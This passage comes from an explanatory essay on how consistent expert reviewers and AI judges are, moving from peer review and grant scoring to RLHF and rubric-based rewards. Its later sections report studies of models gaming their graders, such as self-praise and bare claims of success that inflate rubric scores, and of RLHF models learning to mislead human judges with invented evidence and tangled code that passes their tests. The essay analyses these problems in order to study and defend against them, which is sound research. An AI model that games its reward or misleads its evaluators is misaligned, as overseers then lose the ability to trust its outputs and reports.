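Resource allocation is easier to study, because conferences and funders make thousands of similar decisions. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2014, 166 papers completed the experiment, and the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger 2021 experiment, in which both committees accepted 99 of 882 papers, neither accepted 580, and they split on 203, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have split on 35%.

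In 2021, the second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted, and it confirmed 85% of the first's rejections. Agreement on rejections was higher largely because most papers are rejected. Even committees choosing at random would confirm 77% of rejections and only 23% of acceptances. For both acceptances and rejections, the real committees closed about a third of the gap between random and perfect agreement, so these figures don't show that reviewers recognise bad work more reliably than good work.

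*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a grant application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise made almost no difference to these figures.

Choosing the very best work is even harder. The two NeurIPS committees picked 29 and 25 papers for talks, and only 3 were on both lists. The committees also did poorly at noticing possible harm. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other 22, again with only 3 in common.

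Some of the 203 split decisions were close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the other committee's reviews to the people who had overseen the decisions, and received responses about 99 papers. In 48% of the responses, the overseer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the overseer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right.

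In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will spot such a flaw, but averaging their scores could hide the finding. The conference therefore rejected any paper in which either committee found a fatal flaw, including four that the other committee had accepted.

### What the reviewers have in common

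In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence reanalyzed the scores from 2014, when they had chaired the conference's selection. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they corrected for harshness, the shared part and the particular opinion each accounted for about half of the variation.

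They call the common part objective quality, but it also contains any mistake that all the reviewers make. For example, they point out that if both committees chose papers by counting the references, their decisions would be consistent but wrong. They add that inconsistent errors may be preferable, because a good but unusual paper then has some chance of being accepted.

Averaging should remove much of the variation that comes from individual opinions. If those opinions were independent, the half-and-half split implies that the average of three reviews would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of three others. The two committees' averages correlated at only 0.55, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another. If so, some of the agreement within a committee came from errors that its members shared but the other committee did not.

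Grant reviewers seem to agree even less. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting with 134,991 and keeping 89,284 for the main analysis. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single reviewer, it ranged from 0.18 at one funder to 0.29 at another. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of an average over k independent reviewers is

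k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r)

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.75 as good. Reaching it would take 8 reviewers at the funder with the most reliable reviewers and 14 at the funder with the least reliable, but both used fewer than 5 on average. The formula behind these estimates also counts any bias that all the reviewers share as reliability.

Replacing a few erratic reviewers would not reduce disagreement much, though clearer criteria might help a little. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. They conclude that most of it comes from ambiguity in particular applications and from the ordinary variability of human judgement.

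In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in panels like the agency's own. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer together than two scores for different applications. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some of them after revision, so there were no hopeless applications for the reviewers to agree about.

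*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found the opposite, high agreement among the experts who scored proposals for a European research programme. It suggests the agreement may be partly because the proposals were good and scored highly. If every reviewer gives every proposal between 85 and 95 out of 100, their scores are always close, but they may still disagree completely about which proposals are best, which is what a funder needs to know when it has money for only one in ten.

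### Whether the scores predict results

Some researchers have compared reviewers' scores with later results, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest such study in 2015, covering more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They found that grants with better scores consistently led to more publications and citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They objected that many of the grants had scores too poor to win funding today, and kept only the 102,740 that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. Among these, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of grants, one with more citations than the median and one with fewer, the grant with the better score would be the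 more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

The two results are compatible because reviewers may be able to tell a strong proposal from a weak one but not from a slightly stronger one. Even the weak relationship could matter to a funder that makes thousands of decisions. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in percentile score was associated with about 10 more citations on average. A ten-point improvement would correspond to nearly 100 more citations, and the median grant had about 128. Fang and colleagues warn that part of this link may not reflect reviewers' skill, because newer grants tended to have better scores and their papers appeared when researchers were citing one another more.

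Both analyses include only funded grants, a common limitation of funding records. Suppose one panel rejects every hopeless proposal and chooses at random among the good ones, while another chooses at random among all proposals. Scores would not predict results among the funded projects for either panel, although the first panel is far more useful. Telling the panels apart requires some idea of what the rejected projects would have produced. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examines 227 successful applications out of 2,063, so it lacks outcomes for the other 1,836.

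Conferences offer a partial way around this, because rejected papers already exist and can still appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Among these, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was only 0.22. Among accepted papers it was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. However, accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

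The comparison still depends on people from the same field. If reviewers and the researchers who later cite the papers both overrate fashionable topics, review scores will predict citations partly because both groups make the same mistake.

Fang and colleagues suggest identifying the top 20% of applications and choosing among them by lottery, and they note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for some grants. They propose it mainly to save effort, but it would also give funders better evidence of whether reviewers can rank applications within the top group, because they could check whether the winners' scores predicted their results.

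### When to trust an expert's intuition

Some professionals do develop excellent judgement. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced firefighters who sensed that a building was about to collapse before they could explain why. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

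An anaesthetist meets both conditions, since a patient's vital signs respond within minutes. An analyst estimating how often a large ammonia tank will rupture does not meet both. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates for the refrigerated tank ranged from one rupture in a million years to one in 100 million years, so an analyst could spend a career on such tanks without learning which figure was closer. Grant reviewers are somewhere in between, because they can look up what a funded project published, but only years later.

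Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their expertise in a funding application's subject disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement. The researchers had expected the specialists to agree more. This doesn't prove that specialists judge worse, because they may notice real difficulties that others miss, but a funder can't assume that hiring them will produce a more consistent ranking.

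### What structured procedures add

Organisations often try to improve judgement by having experts discuss a case. The Marie Curie paper cites earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable. Similarly, in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before reviewers held discussions with the authors and one another, and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had moved both committees towards a paper's true quality, their scores should have come closer together. Discussion can still uncover a fatal flaw, which an average score may not show.

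The Delphi method is designed to let experts learn from each other with less pressure to conform. Experts answer a question anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and sometimes the reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. After several rounds, the coordinator combines the final answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than ordinary discussion groups or an average of people's first answers. Many of those experiments used students and questions with known answers, such as almanac facts, so they are weak evidence about forecasts of rare accidents. If all the experts start with the same false belief, the summary may only make them more confident in it.

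Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a method that tests experts before relying on their judgments. The experts answer questions from their own field to which the organiser knows or will soon learn the answers. The organiser then gives more weight to those whose estimates and margins of error were accurate, and can also see whether all the experts erred in the same direction.

Field trials can supply such questions for part of the ammonia problem. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes an exercise from 2021 to 2024 in which 21 teams modelled how released ammonia spreads, and the organisers compared the predictions with measurements from trials in the 1980s and 1990s. An analyst who consistently predicts too short a cloud can learn that from the measurements. The trials provide no check on estimates of how often a truck will move while still connected.

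## Training experiments on fuzzy tasks that people can judge

In the first successes of RLHF, the people who supplied the feedback disagreed on about a quarter of their comparisons, and the models still improved a great deal. Grant reviewers and conference committees also disagree often, but their judgements may still be consistent enough to train a model on.

### Summaries and instructions

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a team at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. People read a post and chose between two summaries, and the team used their choices for RLHF. The team also trained models to imitate the summaries that the posters had written. Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred those of an imitation-trained model ten times as large 43% of the time.

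The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, which the judges tended to like. Even after a correction for length, judges preferred a larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the authors' own about 65% of the time, so length does not explain the result.

The researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons, and the hired judges agreed with the researchers on 77%. If each judge picks the better summary 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two judges will agree on about 73% of comparisons, and a majority of five will be right 97% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons pools judgements in a similar way. As with the conference reviewers, though, the agreement rate can't show whether the mistakes were independent.

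When the team optimised too hard, people liked the summaries less, an early case of the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues later measured.

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a much wider range of tasks. They started with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, and trained it to follow instructions, calling the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who mainly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when the team added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt.

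Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, weighted towards those a program can score, such as classification. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. In these comparisons, training on noisy judgements about the tasks customers wanted worked better than training on clean labels for other tasks.

The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. To check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of 40 people, the team hired new contractors who had supplied no training data. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Reward models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the other contractors' choices 70% of the time. When an answer should come entirely from a supplied text, a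 careful reader can check it for invented facts. On these tasks, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

These experiments are strong evidence that RLHF doesn't fail just because there is no rule for good work. But the tasks take a person only minutes to judge, and the people who judged the results were similar to those who gave the feedback.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

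Comparisons are expensive to collect, and a reward model's scores come without reasons, so developers have turned to rubrics, which make the criteria visible. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on about 20,000 medical questions and the other on about as many science questions.

For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then decided which criteria an answer satisfied. The reward was the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

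Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. A small rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | yes | no | no |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Mentions resting the knee | 0.3 | no | yes | no |
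| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.90** | **0.66** | **0.31** |

Answer A earns 2.6 of the 2.9 available points. The blank answer earns 0.9 because it gives no bad advice. Giving a blank answer points does little harm here, since training compares each answer with others to the same question. The average reward of these three answers is 0.62, so training makes answers like A much more likely and blank ones less likely. If every answer earned full marks, the rubric would provide no training signal.

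Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for an overall mark from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better than adding up weights. Compared with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, the rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A generic rubric used for every question did worse than rubrics written for each one.

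A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. The team trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The model trained with only a 1-to-10 mark from a judge scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer instead raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%, about as good as the physicians' rubrics at 34.8%. Developers can expect a smaller gain on tasks that have no trustworthy reference answer.

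GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond, because those questions have known answers.

Rubrics have since spread to writing, scientific assistance and other open-ended work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes them as useful even where a program can check the final answer. In one line of work, rubrics penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result. In another, combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones outperformed either kind alone.

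### Training models to plan research

The experiment closest to resource allocation, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), trained models to write research plans. The researchers used published papers as a guide to what a good plan should contain, so that they could give feedback on plans without carrying them out.

A model read each paper and wrote up to three examples. Each example had a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan, and a reference solution based on what the paper's researchers did. A second model chose the best example and cut its criteria to ten. The machine-learning training set contained 6,872 goals, each from a different paper accepted at a major conference. The team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight other quantitative fields, including physics and economics.

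The 30-billion-parameter model in training received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans. The copy also received the criteria and the reference solution, which should make grading easier than planning. For each criterion, the grader had to list any of seven general faults it found in the relevant part of the plan, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or wasted effort. A criterion counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. A plan that satisfied six of the ten criteria earned 0.6, minus a full point if it exceeded 750 words.

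After training, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the new model's plans with the original model's. Three experts judged each of 100 goals.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70% |
| Better at meeting the requirements | 77% |
| More thorough and robust | 73% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73% |
| Clearer to carry out | 44% |
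| More feasible, with less unnecessary complexity | 36% |

The average rating rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, but when all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice. This is the best evidence here that rubric rewards can improve research judgement, because human experts who had played no part in the training made the final comparison.

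The weak results on feasibility matter for resource allocation because funders have to weigh a project's potential benefits against its cost. Goel and colleagues trace the problem to the grader. As training continued, the grader gave the plans higher marks for saving cost and effort, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, gave them lower ones. The two models' overall scores also began to diverge after about 120 training steps, as the plans accumulated unnecessary detail. The team used the version of the trained model from step 100 for its main results.

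The rubrics also reward resemblance to the original paper. One goal in the set is to find a way to improve the instructions that AI models read before using a software tool. One of its criteria requires a trial-and-error method, apparently because the paper used one. A plan that checked the instructions against the tool's source code and corrected them would lose that point even if it worked better. The experts rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, but a model trained this way still has some incentive to rediscover what researchers have already done.

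The score is a poor measure of whether research succeeds. In tests with a smaller model, the best training method scored 29.7%, while the reference solutions, which summarise research accepted by leading conferences, scored only 24.1%. Goel and colleagues explain that the summaries were vague and left out important details, so the comparison reflects how thoroughly a plan is written up more than whether it would work.

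Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 73% figure for better results is the experts' prediction. The team also left people to decide which goals were new and valuable enough to pursue. The model learned to plan a given project, but not to choose between projects as a funder must.

### Fooling the judge

Judge models sometimes accept answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested several leading models of the time on judging whether answers were correct. GPT-4o accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time. The researchers then trained their own judge models to resist these tricks, which reduced the models' error rate to nearly zero.

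A model can also earn high rubric scores by asserting that its answer is correct, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. The paper's remedy is a judge that must quote the lines of the answer that support each content criterion and is told to ignore bare claims of success.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how such tricks develop by giving a judge a known bias. One judge model scored answers against a rubric in the normal way. A second looked for a feature such as self-praise and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found it. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the combined score and tracked the normal score separately. The table shows how the models trained on medical questions did on HealthBench.

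| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 |
| Judge with no added bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The bonuses for words and blessings removed most of the benefit of training, but the models still ended up slightly better than they started. The bonus for self-praise left the model considerably worse. When the team trained models to follow instructions instead, three of the four biases lowered their scores below the starting point. The fourth, for phrases of blessing, had no effect because the model rarely produced such phrases and never learned to use them to get the bonus. A bias towards a particular format on the medical questions had no effect for the same reason.

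A short trial may miss a bias that the model takes longer to exploit. On the instruction-following task, the model began to exploit the bonus for certain words at step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at step 478. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, so Wang and colleagues think that training for quality may have discouraged it at first.

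Ordinary judges make enough errors for a model to exploit, even when nobody plants one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal's team had also used, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which is larger and costs more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked both judges' decisions but supplied no rewards.

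At regular intervals, the team measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as satisfied were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions by the end of training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the answer was only on a related topic. In the warfarin example, a judge might count a general remark about taking care when mixing medicines as a warning about bleeding. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, but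 the similar proportions suggest that it will still make all three kinds.

### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect judge would still reward bad answers if the rubric omitted something important. The small rubric above doesn't cover alcohol, so an answer could meet all four criteria, add that patients on warfarin can drink as much as they like, and still earn full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem in the medical model trained with the strong judge. When the three panel models used the rubric to compare its answers with the original model's, they chose the trained model's answer on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answer on 78%. Training raised completeness by 1.1 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

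The likely cause is that 90% of the weight in these rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or avoiding a fault. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it might mislead. After training, the model met 43% of the first kind of criterion, up from 28%, but slightly fewer of the second kind than before. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims. This explanation is tentative because the team describes the link as a correlation and trained each model only once.

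The panel's verdict without a rubric could also be wrong, since it too comes from AI models. But judge models usually favour long answers, so that bias can't explain why the panel preferred the shorter ones here.

HealthBench has a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on inclusion. Some of the reported gains on it may therefore come from longer, more complete answers that a doctor would not prefer. In the research-plan experiment, however, human experts preferred the trained model. The 750-word limit, the check for general faults and stopping early probably all helped.

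### Attempts to fix it

Most fixes change the judge or the training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a different random selection of criteria at each training step, so a model that has learned to satisfy a badly worded criterion gains nothing from doing so when that criterion is absent. This can't help with a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's own defects in place, and it tries to repair them before training starts.

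Other researchers try to detect when training has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads the training logs and looks for when a model starts to exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. If training is working, the two probabilities move closer together, because the model is learning to do what the rubric describes without being shown it.

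With the weak judge, this improvement stopped partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen no reason to stop. But the measure uses the rubric as its standard, so it is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric has left out.

### How far graders agree

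The tasks so far are short compared with a safety assessment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) studied longer professional work, such as legal documents, financial forecasts and engineering designs. OpenAI collected tasks from experienced people in 44 occupations. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

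Two experts agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. OpenAI's automatic grader, which uses GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the grader's improvement over chance was about three quarters as large as the experts'.

That average hides lower agreement on stronger models, which is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model with such a grader. The experts agreed with one another most about weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, the comparisons become harder and the experts' feedback noisier. The automatic grader also agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier findings that models often favour their own answers. They still recommend human experts for grading.

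Automatic graders do better on narrow questions. The models on the panel that checked the medical and science answers had to decide only whether an answer met a single criterion, and they matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another. Choosing the better of two research plans was harder. The majority verdict of three leading models had a kappa of 0.30 with the experts' verdict, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models and the experts each chose the trained model's plan 70% of the time, a kappa of 0.30 would mean they agreed on about 70% of pairs, compared with 58% by chance. Goel and colleagues conclude that the models' verdicts are noisy for any single plan but useful for comparing averages.

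### When the evaluator shares the judge's taste

Most of these experiments detect a bad reward by checking whether a better judge disagrees with it. *Rubric Dropout* grades the model's answers twice, once with the judge that supplies the reward and once with a stronger model from another family. If the first score rises during training while the second falls, the model is probably exploiting the judge that supplies the reward. A constant bias in either judge can't cause a false alarm, because it shifts that judge's scores by the same amount throughout training.

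This test fails if both judges overrate, by the same amount, something that the model can learn to produce. Suppose training lowers an answer's quality by 4 points but makes it more polished. The training judge adds 10 points for the polish, so its score rises by 6. If the stronger judge adds only 6 points, its score rises by 2, and the growing gap is a warning even though both scores rose. If the stronger judge also adds 10 points, both scores rise by 6, and a developer has no sign that quality fell.

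Something similar happened in the experiments with planted biases. Arena-Hard, one of the general benchmarks, uses a model to choose between answers. The model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction-following task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the model trained without the bias. But its score on a dedicated test of instruction following had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7. Wang and colleagues suspect that its new habits happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

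Using judges from several companies reduces this risk only to the extent that their biases differ, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may share errors with the judges it checks. Human experts can reveal biases that only models have, as they did when they found the trained model's research plans needlessly complex. But they can't reveal a mistake they all share, and machine-learning researchers may, for example, all be too fond of elaborate experiments. Detecting a shared mistake requires an experiment in which the people running it know the right answer and the judge doesn't.

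## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the right answer

In these experiments, judges accept or reject a model's answers, and the experimenter compares their verdicts with an answer key the judges can't see. The experimenter can then measure how often people approve of the model's work separately from how often the work is right, which isn't possible with ordinary RLHF data.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. The judges accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so their approval rate is 60%. After training, the model still gets 50 right, but the judges accept 30 wrong answers instead of 20, so the approval rate rises to 70%. A developer who sees only the approval rate would think the model had improved. With the answer key, the developer can see that the judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, has risen from 40% to 60%.

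### More convincing but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, from the QuALITY collection, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The answer key came from several people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, from the APPS collection, the model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the collection's tests for that puzzle, about 34 on average.

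On the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about these passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The team therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

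Human judges then assessed answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each answer. The 10 programmers, all students who knew Python, had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

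| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on these passages | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more often than right. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from the model failing different questions.

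The judges took as much care with the trained models as with the original ones. The readers used their full three minutes with both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. The original reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model stuck to its answer and invented more convincing evidence for it. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so judges stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the collection's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but passed every test the judge wrote.

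Wen and colleagues also ran the same kind of training with rewards based on the answer key. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the models had learned to mislead people because of flaws in the original reward.

Safety assessments often rely on probes, which are detectors that read a model's internal activity. Researchers had previously built a probe that identified faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. An improved version of that probe did little better than guessing on programs from the model that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

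### A model that could not read the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the training program cut them to 482. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the short and full versions, it classified 86–88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage.

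A model in this position can't find the right answer, and its reward model couldn't identify it anyway, so the model can only increase its reward by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then fixed the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is the rate expected from guessing. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from being able to read the full passage.

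Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges can't check long texts either. That fairly describes the judges in this study, who had three minutes for a passage that takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. But it is a weak reason to hide the passage from the model in training, since a developer who wants correct answers would let the model read it.

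The critique does not refute all of the original finding. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the repaired model's remaining wrong answers might still fool more people than before. They also did not retrain the programming model, for which the cuts were milder and affected about a third of the puzzles. However, a strict limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to follow. Another weakness is the poor quality of the answers in APPS, and *When does debate help a weak judge?* stopped using the dataset for that reason. If a faulty test rejects a good program, a judge who rightly accepts that program counts as fooled.

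*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but the answers also contained more misleading language, such as empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). On a test of political neutrality, the increases in such language ranged from about 4% to 10%.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute how strongly that incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF. On the reading task, the effect depended on whether the model could do better by being right. When it could read the passage, RLHF mostly taught it to find the correct answer, even though its reward came from a general model of people's preferences.

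### Critics

If judges miss flaws, a developer can train another model to point them out. Leike's team did this for code, using RLHF to train a critic on ChatGPT answers to which people had added documented bugs. Leike roughly estimated that getting the same improvement in bug-finding from the model's initial training would take 30 times as much computing power.

But the team measured this gain on the same kind of inserted bugs that the critic had trained on. The test with human judges, which had an inconclusive result, used mistakes that a model had made itself. A critic trained to find bugs that people insert may be less useful for finding a model's own mistakes.

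### Making answers easier to check

A developer can train the model to write answers that are easier to judge, instead of helping the judge. Leike's team tried this on primary-school maths problems with three models. They trained an honest prover to solve each problem and convince a small verifier that the solution was right, and a sneaky prover to convince the verifier of a wrong solution. The verifier learned to tell the two apart, so the honest prover had to write solutions that a weak judge could distinguish from convincing wrong ones.

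The team then showed the honest prover's solutions to people and gave them only 45 seconds to judge each one, because the problems were easy. As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people's accuracy went down. Leike was surprised that training against a small model helped human judges at all.

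Training for clearer solutions limited accuracy, and the honest prover ended up well short of what the team thought it could reach. Leike suggests letting the model think privately before it writes a solution for the judge, which the team had not tried. The method also needs an answer key during training to check whether each prover has done its job. To use the method for a safety assessment, a developer would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the model keeps writing checkable arguments when the answers are unknown.

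### Debate when the judge lacks the text

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model defends an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF in that the judge hears from only one side.

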